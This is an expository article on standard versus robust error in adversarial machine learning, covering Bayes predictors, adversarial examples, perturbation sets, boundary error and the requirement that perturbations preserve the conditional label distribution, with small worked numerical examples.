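# Standard and Robust Error under Perturbations That Preserve the Label Distribution

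## Predictors, losses and adversarial examples

In supervised learning, a predictor is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a guess at a target, such as the name of the animal in the photograph. Researchers usually measure a predictor's expected loss on unaltered inputs, which is called its standard error (unrelated to the standard error of a statistical estimate). Its robust error is its expected loss when an adversary makes the worst allowed small alteration to each input. Training methods that lower robust error often raise standard error, and Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) set out to explain why in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. They allow only alterations that leave the distribution of the target given the input unchanged.

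### Inputs, targets and noisy labels

Write x for an input and y for its target. In classification the target is one of finitely many labels; in regression it is a number. The data come from a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability that a particular input and a particular target turn up together. It splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

The first factor, the marginal distribution P(x), describes how often each input occurs, regardless of its target. The second, the conditional label distribution P(y|x), describes how targets are distributed for a given input.

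An input often doesn't determine its label, so P(y|x) spreads its probability over more than one value. For example, some people write a 1 with a long upstroke and others write a 7 without a crossbar, and the two can look the same. If a particular mark is a 1 in 70% of cases and a 7 in the other 30%, then P(y = 1|x) = 0.7 and P(y = 7|x) = 0.3. Even the most skilled reader can't tell from the image alone which digit the writer meant.

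Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, measured this sort of disagreement on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. About six readers labeled each image, answering yes, no or unsure to whether it showed each digit from 0 to 9. Their labels varied on 39.63% of the 3,045 images in the study. That figure overstates how ambiguous MNIST is, because the researchers picked images to balance easy, ambiguous and hard cases, and most of MNIST is easy. For about 3% of the images, the readers' top label differed from the original one.

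Their work also shows that "the target" needs a precise definition. MNIST labels record the digit the writer meant, so a digit meant as a 7 is labeled 7 even if most onlookers read it as a 1. P(y = 7|x) is then the share of people producing this mark who meant a 7, whereas if the target is what onlookers read, it is the share of people looking at the mark who read a 7. These shares can differ for the same image, so any claim about P(y|x) assumes a particular way of producing labels.

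Datasets usually do not show P(y|x). Most images come with only one label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) points out that when several annotators disagree, standard data pipelines collapse their answers into a single hard label before training, for instance by majority vote. One label per image is compatible with many conditional distributions, so anyone who relies on a particular P(y|x) generally has to argue for it.

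### Losses and the Bayes predictor

A loss function ℓ measures how bad it is to output f(x) when the target is y. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its expected value is the probability of misclassification. Squared loss is (y − f(x))² and suits numerical targets. Log loss applies to predictors that output a probability for every label instead of a single label. It equals −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability that the predictor gave to the true label. This loss is zero when q(y) = 1 and grows without limit as q(y) approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

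The Bayes predictor is the predictor with the lowest expected loss for a given loss and data distribution. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) constructs it by choosing, for each input x, the output with the lowest expected loss under P(y|x). Minimizing the expected loss at each input also minimizes it on average over all inputs. If two outputs tie for the lowest expected loss, as they would for a mark that is a 1 half the time and a 7 half the time, there is more than one Bayes predictor.

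The Bayes predictor's output depends on the loss. Under 0-1 loss, predicting label g has an expected loss of 1 − P(y = g|x), so the best prediction is the most likely label. For the ambiguous mark, this is "1", which is wrong 30% of the time, while "7" is wrong 70% of the time.

Under squared loss the best answer is the conditional mean, m = E[y|x]. To see why, take any output t and split its expected loss:

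E[(y − t)²|x] = E[(y − m)²|x] + (m − t)²

The first term on the right is the variance of the target, which no choice of t affects. The second vanishes only at t = m. (Squared loss is a bad match for digit labels read as numbers: it would answer the ambiguous mark with 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 7 = 2.8, which nobody wrote. If the target is instead 1 for a seven and 0 for a one, the mean is 0.3, the probability of a seven.)

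Expected log loss is lowest when the predictor reports the whole conditional distribution P(y|x). Reporting another distribution q raises the expected loss by the sum over labels of P(y|x) · log(P(y|x)/q(y)). This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. For the ambiguous mark, reporting probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 gives an average loss of 0.61, in natural logarithms, while reporting 0.99 and 0.01 gives 1.39.

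| Loss | Output of the Bayes predictor | Output for the ambiguous mark | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss | Most likely label | "1" | 0.30 |
| Squared loss | Conditional mean | 0.3 (seven coded as 1, one as 0) | 0.21 |
| Log loss | Whole conditional distribution | 0.7 for "1", 0.3 for "7" | 0.61 |

The last column is never zero here because the label is noisy. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (2016) gives the general expressions, each averaged over inputs: one minus the probability of the most likely label for 0-1 loss, the conditional variance for squared loss, and the conditional entropy for log loss. A single wrong answer therefore doesn't show that a predictor could be improved. Someone who reads the mark as a 1 will be wrong three times in ten, which is the lowest error rate possible.

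Two inputs can also have the same best answer under one loss and different best answers under another. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives the example of two inputs whose probabilities of label 1 are 0.55 and 0.95. The best answer for both is label 1 under 0-1 loss, but the best answers differ under log loss because the predictor has to report the probability.

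The Bayes predictor depends on an input x only through P(y|x). The marginal P(x) sets how much each input weighs in the average loss. Inputs that never occur have no weight, so a predictor may output anything on them without changing its expected loss. In practice, both distributions are unknown, so training searches a family of functions, such as neural networks with a given architecture, for one with a low average loss on a finite sample of input–target pairs. A function chosen this way can do well on typical inputs but badly on inputs very close to them.

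### Adversarial examples

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the term "adversarial example" for an input made by applying a small but intentionally worst-case perturbation to an example from the dataset, so that the model outputs a wrong answer with high confidence. In the paper's best-known case, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda made GoogLeNet, a neural network for classifying images, classify it as a gibbon. The perturbation's size was 0.007 on the network's input scale, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the example and calls the perturbation unnoticeable.

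The pattern is not random. For every pixel value in the image, the gradient of the loss indicates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. The attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues call the fast gradient sign method, moves each value by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises it:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

Random noise of the same size does much less harm because its effects on the output mostly cancel, while the effects of an adversarial perturbation add up. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. The attack changes each value by at most ε but shifts the sum by ε · m · n, which grows with n. Since an image has many pixels, imperceptible changes to them can produce a large change in the output.

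The method also works on very simple models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is little more than such a weighted sum, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. It erred on 1.6% of the ordinary images and on 99% of the images they altered with ε = 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. People can still read the altered digits easily, because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink and a change of a quarter of the scale leaves the two distinguishable.

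### Perturbation balls and adversarial training

Saying that two images look alike is easy; turning this into a rule that a computer can apply is not. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, note how hard it is to give "imperceptible similarity" an operational definition, and that researchers therefore typically put a limit on the size of the perturbation. The usual limit is an ℓp ball of radius ε around x, meaning all inputs x' with

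‖x' − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

where p selects the way of measuring distance. With p = 2 it is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single coordinate, however many coordinates change.

The ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 is a common choice for small color images. An 8-bit image stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts the values between 0 and 1. A radius of 8/255 therefore lets each value move up or down by as much as 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 250 may rise only to 255, because attacks clip the result to the permitted range, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

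The ℓ∞ ball allows each pixel value to change by at most 8/255, but it still contains a huge number of images. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can take 17 settings, the ball contains roughly 10 to the power 3,780 distinct images. That is too many to check one by one, so attacks follow gradients. The choice of p also affects which images are allowed. If all 3,072 values move by the full 8/255, the straight-line distance from the original is about 1.74. An ℓ2 ball of that radius contains the entire ℓ∞ ball, but it also contains images in which one value has moved from its minimum to its maximum, which the ℓ∞ ball excludes.

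Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the norm ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". It fixes what the adversary may do, which makes results reproducible. The ball is defined by pixel values and a radius, without reference to the target y, so the claim that the label stays the same everywhere inside it needs separate justification. So does the same claim for the other perturbations that Raghunathan and colleagues also list, which are small rotations, horizontal flips, changes of brightness or contrast, and the replacement of words by synonyms.

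*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) set out a form of adversarial training that searches the ball around each training input for a point where the current model has a high loss, then trains the model on that point with the original label. The method aims to find the model parameters that minimize the average, over the training pairs (x, y), of the maximum of ℓ(f(x'), y) over all x' in the ball around x.

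### A wrong prediction or a changed answer

Training on a perturbed input with the original label attached assumes that the label is still correct. Goodfellow and colleagues compare adversarial training to a procedure in which the model selects new points for a human to label, except that a rule that "copies labels from nearby points" replaces the human. In the panda example, the copied label is correct because people still see a panda in the altered photograph, so the network was wrong to classify it as a gibbon.

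If we shorten the top bar of a clear 7 a little at a time, most people will at some point read it as a 1. A predictor that switches from "7" to "1" around that point has followed the label, so scoring it against the original "7" counts a correct prediction as an error.

Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example of this in a toy problem. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that interval is divided into cells of width ε with alternating labels, so every input in one cell is negative and every input in the next is positive. The Bayes predictor under 0-1 loss never errs on an unaltered input. But an adversary who may move an input by ε can always push it into a neighboring cell, where the Bayes predictor outputs the other label. If predictions are scored against the original label, the Bayes predictor is then wrong every time, while a predictor that always answers "positive"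 is wrong only half the time. However, the Bayes predictor's answer is correct for the altered input it received.

Some perturbations change the label distribution but not the most likely label. For example, one might lower the probability of a "7" from 0.95 to 0.55, the two values Sevetlidis uses. Under 0-1 loss the best answer is still "7", so a predictor that changes its label makes an error. Under log loss the best prediction is now 0.55, so a predictor that still reports 0.95 is overconfident.

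When an input x changes to x' and the prediction changes with it, the prediction may be wrong or the correct answer may have changed. Telling which requires comparing P(y|x') with P(y|x), because the two predictions alone don't show whether the label distribution changed.

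## The definitions of standard error, robust error and consistent perturbations

Raghunathan and colleagues define robust error using only perturbations from x to x' for which P(y|x') = P(y|x), so the best prediction is the same before and after the perturbation.

### The three formulas

The setup has a predictor f, a loss ℓ and, for each input x, a perturbation set T(x), which contains the inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. The standard error is

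L_std = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

the robust error is

L_rob = E[max over x' in T(x) of ℓ(f(x'), y)]

and the perturbation sets have to satisfy the condition

P(y|x') = P(y|x) for every x' in T(x).

In both errors, E is the average over pairs (x, y) drawn from the joint distribution P(x, y). For the standard error, ℓ compares the predictor's output f(x) with y.

Robust error starts from the same draw of (x, y), but an adversary then replaces x with the x' in T(x) that makes the loss largest. The maximum is inside the average, so the adversary chooses x' separately for each pair, knowing x, y and f. The loss still compares f(x') with the y drawn with x.

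If T(x) is infinite, the losses may approach a limit without reaching it, so there may be no largest loss. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, therefore replace the maximum with a supremum, the smallest number that no loss in the set exceeds. They also show that the average of these worst-case losses can fail to be well defined, because enlarging a region that has a definite probability by a fixed radius can produce one that does not. For inputs that are lists of real numbers, such as images, they solve this by using a broader class of regions (the Lebesgue-measurable sets). These problems do not matter when T(x) is finite.

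The condition on T(x) doesn't involve f, so whether a perturbation is consistent depends only on the data distribution. An adversarial example, by contrast, is always adversarial for a particular model. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, combine the two ideas in a "consistent attack", which must change the model's prediction without changing the score that determines the true label probabilities.

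Consistency requires that if P(y = 1|x) is 0.7, then P(y = 1|x') is also 0.7 for every x' in T(x). A value of 0.69 at a single x' violates this condition. Weaker conditions, such as keeping only the most likely label the same, are enough for some losses.

The perturbations that Raghunathan and colleagues give as examples produce sets of very different shapes:

- With horizontal flips, T(x) has just two members, the image and its mirror image.
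- Small rotations form a continuous family with one dial, the angle. In the paper's experiments the adversary may rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and also shift it by up to about 10% of its size.
- Brightness and contrast changes likewise have a dial each, but they act on the pixel values and leave the shapes in place.
- Small ℓp perturbations can alter every pixel value separately.
- Synonym replacement gives a finite set that grows quickly. A sentence with ten replaceable words and two synonyms for each has 3 to the power 10, or 59,049, versions.

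None of the three formulas refers to distance. Flipping a photograph can put a white pixel where there was a black one, which takes the image far outside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, but the definition still allows the flip if it preserves the target. Whether it does depends on the task, since a mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, while a mirrored lowercase b is a d.

### Why robust error is at least as large as standard error

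Suppose that x belongs to T(x), so the adversary may leave the input alone. Then for every pair (x, y) the largest loss over T(x) is at least the loss at x itself:

max over x' in T(x) of ℓ(f(x'), y) ≥ ℓ(f(x), y)

Averaging both sides over all pairs gives L_rob ≥ L_std. The argument works for any predictor and any loss, and it does not use the consistency condition.

Robust error is guaranteed to be at least as large as standard error only when x is in T(x). Suppose that nine photographs in ten face left and that T(x) contains only the mirror image of x. A predictor that is right on every right-facing photograph and wrong on every left-facing one has a standard error of 0.9. Its robust error is only 0.1, because the adversary has to mirror every photograph, which makes most of them face right. Raghunathan and colleagues don't list "x is in T(x)" as a separate requirement, but they state that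 standard error bounds robust error from below, which relies on something like it.

The standard and robust errors are equal when no substitution raises the loss, for example when f is constant on each T(x). Adding members to T(x) can raise the robust error but cannot lower it.

Robust error can be much higher than standard error. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a neural network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes. It classified 95.2% of the test images correctly, but only 0.8% after an attack altered them within an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. On the test images, its standard error was 4.8% and its robust error was at least 99.2%.

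### An example with four inputs

We can compute everything exactly in a small example with four possible inputs, a, a', b and b', and two labels, 0 and 1. The inputs a and b each occur with probability 0.45, and their rare variants a' and b' each occur with probability 0.05. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 on a and a', and with probability 0.2 on b and b'. The adversary may swap a with a' and b with b', so the perturbation sets are {a, a'} and {b, b'}. Neither swap changes the label distribution, so the condition holds.

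Under 0-1 loss, the Bayes predictor outputs 1 on a and a' and 0 on b and b'. We compare it with a second predictor that differs only on a', where it outputs 0. The last three columns of the table give the probability that each input occurs and the predictor gets it wrong.

| Input | Probability | P(y = 1) | Bayes predictor, with or without adversary | Second predictor, no adversary | Second predictor, with adversary |
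|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| a' | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| b | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| b' | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.60 |

The Bayes predictor has a standard error of 0.15, all of it due to noisy labels. Its robust error is also 0.15 because it makes the same prediction on both members of each set, so the adversary cannot increase the error by swapping them.

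The second predictor has a standard error of 0.19. Its mistake on a' adds only 0.04 to this, because a' is rare. But the adversary can also reach a' from a, which is common. Whenever the input is a or a', the adversary can choose between an input on which the predictor outputs 1 and one on which it outputs 0, and one of these outputs is always wrong. The predictor therefore errs on all of these inputs, which make up half of the data, and its robust error is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.60. A mistake on x' adds to standard error in proportion to the probability of x', but to robust error in proportion to the total probability of the inputs from which the adversary can reach x'.

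Robust error also depends on whether the adversary knows the label. When the input is a, the adversary substitutes a' if the label is 1 and leaves a in place if the label is 0, because the predictor is already wrong in that case. The predictor is then wrong on all of that half of the data. An adversary who had to choose before seeing the label would do best to always present a', which would make the predictor wrong on 90% of that half and bring the total error to 0.55. The definition of Raghunathan and colleagues puts the maximum inside the average over both inputs and labels, so it gives 0.60.

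### Robust error as standard error plus boundary error

For 0-1 loss, Zhang and colleagues split robust error into two parts:

robust error = standard error + boundary error

Boundary error is the probability that the predictor classifies x correctly but outputs a wrong label for some point in T(x). Zhang and colleagues define it for two labels and a norm ball, as the probability that x is correctly classified and lies within distance ε of the decision boundary, where the predictor switches from one label to the other.

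The equation holds because, under 0-1 loss, each pair (x, y) that counts toward robust error does so in exactly one of two ways. Either the predictor is wrong on x, which contributes to standard error, or it is right on x but the adversary can make it wrong, which contributes to boundary error.

In the four-input example, the second predictor is right on a when the label is 1, which has probability 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405, and the adversary can overturn these answers by substituting a'. The predictor is also right on a' when the label is 0, which has probability 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and the adversary can overturn these answers by substituting a. The adversary cannot overturn any answers on b and b'. The boundary error is therefore 0.41, and adding the standard error of 0.19 gives the robust error of 0.60 shown in the table. The Bayes predictor has a boundary error of zero.

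Boundary error is never larger than the probability that the prediction changes anywhere within T(x), which we can compute without labels. For the second predictor this probability is 0.50, which is 0.09 more than its boundary error because it includes cases in which the prediction changes but was already wrong. Zhang and colleagues use this idea in a training method called TRADES. One term of its objective penalizes wrong answers on the original inputs, and the other penalizes differences between the outputs on x and on the worst x' in the ball. The second term doesn't contain y, and a weight sets its importance relative to the first.

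With other losses, robust error minus standard error is still never negative, but it isn't the probability of an event. Under squared loss, a perturbation can make an already inaccurate prediction worse, so the difference combines the error added to good predictions with the error added to bad ones.

### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

In the example we could check every member of every perturbation set, whereas an attack on an image tries only some of them. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, explains why this can't settle the matter. If an attack fools the model on some image, we know that the model can be fooled there. If the attack fails, a different attack might still succeed. The loss that the attack finds is thus at most the true maximum for each image, and its average over the test images is at most their true robust error. (Since the test images are themselves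 a sample, the figure for the whole data distribution may also differ by chance in either direction.)

Suppose an attack on the second predictor finds the substitution of a' for a only half of the time but is otherwise perfect. It misses half of the 0.405 that the substitution would contribute, so it underestimates the robust error, giving about 0.40 when the true value is 0.60.

Running several attacks helps us estimate robust error, provided that we choose the best attack separately for each image. Goodfellow recommends this method and calls it attack bundling. He gives the example of two test images and two attacks, where one attack fools the model only on the first image and the other only on the second. Each attack has an error rate of 50%, so a researcher who reports the best single attack will report 50%. But an adversary who tries both attacks on each image fools the model on both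 images, so the robust error is 100%. The two figures differ because the definition of robust error takes the maximum for each image before averaging, whereas reporting the best single attack takes the maximum after averaging. With n images and n attacks that each work on a different image, the reported error would be 1/n and the robust error would still be 100%.

This is now common practice. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that AutoAttack gives no indication of how close it gets to the worst case, so a high score may reflect a strong model or a weak attack. They built combinations from a larger pool of attacks and tested them on 13 models that they hadn't used to build the combinations. For ℓ2 perturbations, their combination did at least as well as AutoAttack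 on 12 of the 13 models when limited to 4,000 passes through the model, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. For ℓ∞ perturbations, it did at least as well on at most 10. But they compared attacks with the best result that any attack in their pool achieved, which is only a bound, so the distance to the true robust error remains unknown.

The CIFAR-10 figures of Raghunathan and colleagues have the same limitation. They ran a 20-step gradient-based attack for ℓ∞ perturbations and searched a grid of rotations and shifts. The limitation hardly matters for the ordinarily trained network, because the attack already succeeded on 99.2% of the images. An adversarially trained network had a robust error of 54.2% under the same attack, so a stronger attack could raise that figure by much more.

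### Why the condition belongs to the definition

Scoring f(x') against the label that came with x is a fair test of the predictor only if that label is as likely at x' as at x.

Changing one number in the four-input example shows why perturbations need to be consistent. Let the probability of label 1 on a' be 0.4 instead of 0.9, and keep everything else the same, including the perturbation sets. The swap of a and a' is no longer consistent. The best answer on a' is now 0, so the second predictor has become the Bayes predictor, with a standard error of 0.165. Its robust error is still 0.60, because the adversary can still choose between its two answers on a and a'. This robust error originally resulted from a wrong answer on a', but it now results from the right one. L_rob is the same in both cases, and only the condition on T(x) rules out the second.

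Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, describe the mismatch as a form of label noise. If a perturbation changes the label distribution, some of the labels that perturbed inputs inherit in adversarial training are wrong. Dong and colleagues prove that the share of wrong labels is at least the average total variation distance between the inherited and true distributions, minus a small allowance for sampling. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of labels. In the modified example, a label inherited from a is 1 with probability 0.9, while a label drawn from the true distribution at a' is 1 with probability 0.4. The distance is 0.5, so at least half of the labels that a' inherits from a would be wrong. Their argument concerns training, but robust error inherits labels in the same way, so the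 noise also affects the test score.

They also offer some experimental evidence. When they trained networks on a fixed set of adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images with the original labels, the test error fell and then rose markedly during training, as one would expect with noisy labels. There was no such rise with random noise, even at a much larger radius. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, since adversarial and random perturbations differ in more than their effect on labels.

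*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same problem affects predictors that output probabilities. If P(y|x) varies within the ball, even a model that outputs the true distribution at every input may not have the lowest robust error. In the modified example, such a model outputs a probability of 0.9 for label 1 on a and 0.4 on a'. When the input is a and the label is 1, the adversary can substitute a' and raise the log loss from 0.11 to 0.92, even though the model's output on a' is correct. Pang and colleagues respond by changing the definition of robust error to compare the output on x' with P(y|x'), whereas Raghunathan and colleagues keep the usual formula and restrict the perturbations.

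Pang and colleagues also define a constant that measures how far a perturbation set is from meeting the restriction. It is the largest distance between P(y|x) and P(y|x') over all x' in the set, averaged over inputs x. The constant is zero in the original example. In the modified one, the largest total variation distance is 0.5 for half of the data and zero for the rest, so the constant is 0.25. Nobody can compute it exactly for real datasets, because P(y|x) is unknown.

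A consistent perturbation preserves the label distribution but doesn't guarantee that each label drawn from it would be the same, as Vilucchio and colleagues point out for noisy labels. The adversary sees the drawn label and can exploit this. Against the second predictor in the original example, it presents a' when the label is 1 and a when the label is 0. Every label that accompanies a' is then 1, even though P(y = 1|a') is 0.9. But the adversary can only do this because the predictor treats a and a' differently, and under the consistency condition there is no reason to do so.

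*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same group, describes the perturbation set as the "inputs on which the predictor is expected to match the target y". The condition justifies that expectation. It also requires P(y|x') to exist, so the 2019 paper gives every member of its perturbation sets a positive probability of occurring, as the four-input example does for a' and b'.

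If the ball used to measure robust error also contains inconsistent perturbations, the attack's result is still a lower bound on the robust error for that ball. However, it is no longer a lower bound on the consistent robust error, which counts only the consistent perturbations in the ball, because some of the attack's successes may be cases like the modified a', where the predictor was right to change its answer.

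## How much of the label distribution has to stay the same

Raghunathan and colleagues require the whole distribution P(y|x) to be the same at x and x'. Other versions of the condition are stricter or weaker, and which ones are enough depends on the loss.

### From the same score to the same most likely label

Vilucchio and colleagues set the strictest condition. They consider two labels and write the probability of the positive one as φ(g(x)), where g gives each input a score and the link function φ turns the score into a probability. They call an attack consistent only if it leaves the score, and therefore the label distribution, unchanged.

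The converse, that preserving the label distribution preserves the score, holds if φ is strictly increasing, because only equal scores then give equal probabilities. Under the logistic function, for example, scores of 2 and 3 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.95. The converse fails if labels are noiseless and every input with a score of zero or more is positive. Scores of 2 and 3 then both give a probability of 1, so moving an input from one to the other preserves the label distribution but changes the score.

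With noiseless labels, the consistent robust error of Vilucchio and colleagues therefore leaves out some perturbations that keep the label the same. As they point out, it is a lower bound on the harm that label-preserving perturbations can do, while the ordinary robust error for the ball is an upper bound. The score condition also depends on how the target is written. If we replace every score in the noiseless case with its sign, +1 or −1, no label changes, but the inputs that had scores of 2 and 3 now share a score, so the move between them becomes consistent. A condition on P(y|x) alone doesn't depend on how the target is written.

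An appendix to the 2019 paper by Raghunathan and colleagues lists weaker conditions alongside the requirement that x and x' have the same label distribution. For their purposes, the two inputs need only have the same conditional mean in regression and the same most likely label in classification. In the regression problem they study, the target is a function of x plus Gaussian noise with the same variance at every input, so inputs with equal conditional means also have equal label distributions.

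In general, equal means don't guarantee equal label distributions. Suppose the target is the number of eggs in a nest. At x the number is always 1, while at x' it is 0 with probability 2/3 and 3 with probability 1/3. The mean is 1 at both inputs, but the distributions have no values in common, and the most likely number is 1 at x and 0 at x'.

This can't happen with two labels. If we code them as 0 and 1, the mean is P(y = 1), which determines the whole distribution, so keeping the mean fixed is the same as keeping the distribution fixed. Keeping the most likely label fixed is still a weaker condition. If P(y = 1) is 0.9 at one input and 0.6 at another, the distributions differ, but label 1 is the most likely at both. With two labels, then, the same score implies the same distribution, which implies the same most likely label. With more than two possible values, the same distribution still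 implies the same mean and the same most likely value, but neither of these implies the other.

### Which version each loss needs

In one example, two inputs, u and v, are equally likely, and the adversary can swap either for the other. The probability of label 1 is 0.9 at u and 0.6 at v, so a swap preserves the most likely label but not the label distribution.

Under 0-1 loss, the Bayes predictor outputs 1 on both inputs. It is wrong 10% of the time on u and 40% on v, which gives a standard error of 0.25. The adversary can't raise this, because the output is the same on both inputs.

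Under log loss, the Bayes predictor gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 on u and 0.6 on v, and its standard error is 0.499. The adversary can increase the loss by choosing the input based on the label. When the label is 1, which happens 75% of the time, it presents v, and the loss is 0.51. When the label is 0, it presents u, where the predictor gives that label a probability of only 0.1, and the loss is 2.30. The robust error is 0.75 × 0.51 + 0.25 × 2.30, or 0.959 with unrounded losses. A predictor that ignores the input and always gives label 1 a probability of 0.75 has an error of 0.562 with or without the adversary, and no predictor has a lower robust error.

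Squared loss gives the same pattern, because the Bayes predictor again reports 0.9 and 0.6:

| Loss | Bayes predictor, standard error | Bayes predictor, robust error | Constant forecast of 0.75, both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Squared loss | 0.165 | 0.323 | 0.188 |
| Log loss | 0.499 | 0.959 | 0.562 |

(Under 0-1 loss, the constant forecast counts as predicting label 1.) So with squared loss or log loss, minimizing standard error leads to a much higher robust error, even though the adversary never changes the most likely label.

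Preserving the most likely label isn't always enough for losses on labels either. Suppose that a wrong "1" has a loss of 4 and a wrong "0" has a loss of 1, perhaps because "1" leads to an unpleasant treatment. Answering "1" then has the lower expected loss only if its probability is above 0.8, so the Bayes predictor outputs 1 on u and 0 on v. Its standard error is 0.5, but an adversary who presents v when the label is 1 and u when the label is 0 makes every answer wrong and raises the expected loss to 1.75, compared with 0.75 for always answering "0".

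A perturbation that preserves the whole label distribution P(y|x) also preserves the best output under every loss, because the best output depends on the input only through P(y|x). No weaker condition is enough for all losses, since the best output under log loss is P(y|x) itself. The stricter condition on the score is unnecessary here.

A researcher who has settled on one loss can therefore use a weaker condition and allow more perturbations. But classifiers are usually trained to minimize log loss and tested on 0-1 loss, which counts wrong predictions. An example from Dong and colleagues meets the condition for 0-1 loss but not for log loss. The label at x is certain, while at x' the same label has a probability of 0.9 and the other classes share the remaining 0.1. Under 0-1 loss the best prediction is the same at both points, so it is fair to test for the same prediction at x'. In adversarial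 training, however, every copy of x' is given the label of x, and about 10% of these labels are wrong. A network that fits them under log loss will give the label a probability of 1 at x', when the correct probability is 0.9.

### When the most likely label changes for a few inputs

Real perturbations may preserve the label for most inputs but not all. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, give a condition that allows for this. They describe a perturbation by a kernel Q, which assigns to each input x a probability distribution over its perturbed versions, and they treat the most likely label at an input as its correct label. Suppose we draw x from the data distribution P and then x' from the kernel. The kernel is (P, ε)-label preserving if x and x' have the same correct label with probability at least 1 − ε. Here ε is a probability,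 not the radius of a ball. They remark that the usual assumption in the literature amounts to ε = 0.

They then prove a bound that they themselves call trivial but noteworthy. Let α be the predictor's accuracy on unperturbed inputs, and let δ be the probability that its prediction changes when x becomes x'. Its accuracy on perturbed inputs is then at least

α − ε − δ

Suppose the predictor is right on a share α of inputs, and the perturbation changes the correct label with probability at most ε and the prediction with probability δ. If the predictor was right and neither the label nor the prediction changes, it is still right, so its accuracy on perturbed inputs is at least α − ε − δ. For example, if the predictor is 95% accurate, and the correct label changes 2% of the time and the prediction 10% of the time, then the accuracy on perturbed inputs is at least 83%.

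The bound compares f(x') with the correct label at x', whereas robust error compares it with the original label of x. These labels differ with probability at most ε, so the resulting accuracies differ by at most ε. If an attack has an ε of 0.02, using the original labels misstates its effect on accuracy by at most two percentage points.

The value of ε depends on the attack, so a value for random noise doesn't carry over to other attacks. Suppose that 2% of the points in every ball have a different correct label from the center. Noise spread uniformly over the ball then has ε = 0.02, but an attack that searches the ball for high losses may land on those points every time, which would make ε = 1. Tibo and colleagues also describe a kernel that avoids the problem by drawing only from points with the same correct label as x.

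The condition concerns only the most likely label, so it has the same limits as the weakest condition in the chain. Swapping u and v satisfies it with ε = 0 but can nearly double the Bayes predictor's log loss.

### Whether the adversary sees the label

Consistent perturbations preserve the distribution of labels, not the label drawn on a particular occasion, so an adversary who sees that label can choose a substitute to suit it. This is why the flawed predictor in the four-input example has a robust error of 0.60, but an error of only 0.55 against an adversary who doesn't see the label. The general formula for the error against an adversary who doesn't see the label is

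E[max over x' in T(x) of E[ℓ(f(x'), y)|x]]

where the inner average runs over the labels that x might have. The adversary maximizes this average before anyone draws a label, so it has to choose a single substitute for all of them. The resulting error is never larger than L_rob.

Researchers usually assume that the adversary sees the label. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) states that the adversary knows the classifier and the label of each point. Pydi and Jog build the same assumption into their notation by describing the adversary as a collection of maps, one for each label, so identical images with different labels can move to different places.

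Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, start from the other assumption. They consider a target that lies in the future, and regard it as sensible to suppose that the adversary has no access to it. Their measure of error compares the prediction f(x') with the conditional mean m(x) = E[y|x] instead of with y. They relate it to the usual definition through the inequality

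E[max |f(x') − y|] ≤ E[max |f(x') − m(x)|] + E|y − m(x)|

which follows because the distance from f(x') to y is at most the distance from f(x') to the mean plus the distance from the mean to y. A predictor that does well against the adversary who doesn't see the target therefore also does reasonably well against the one who does, up to the average size of the noise.

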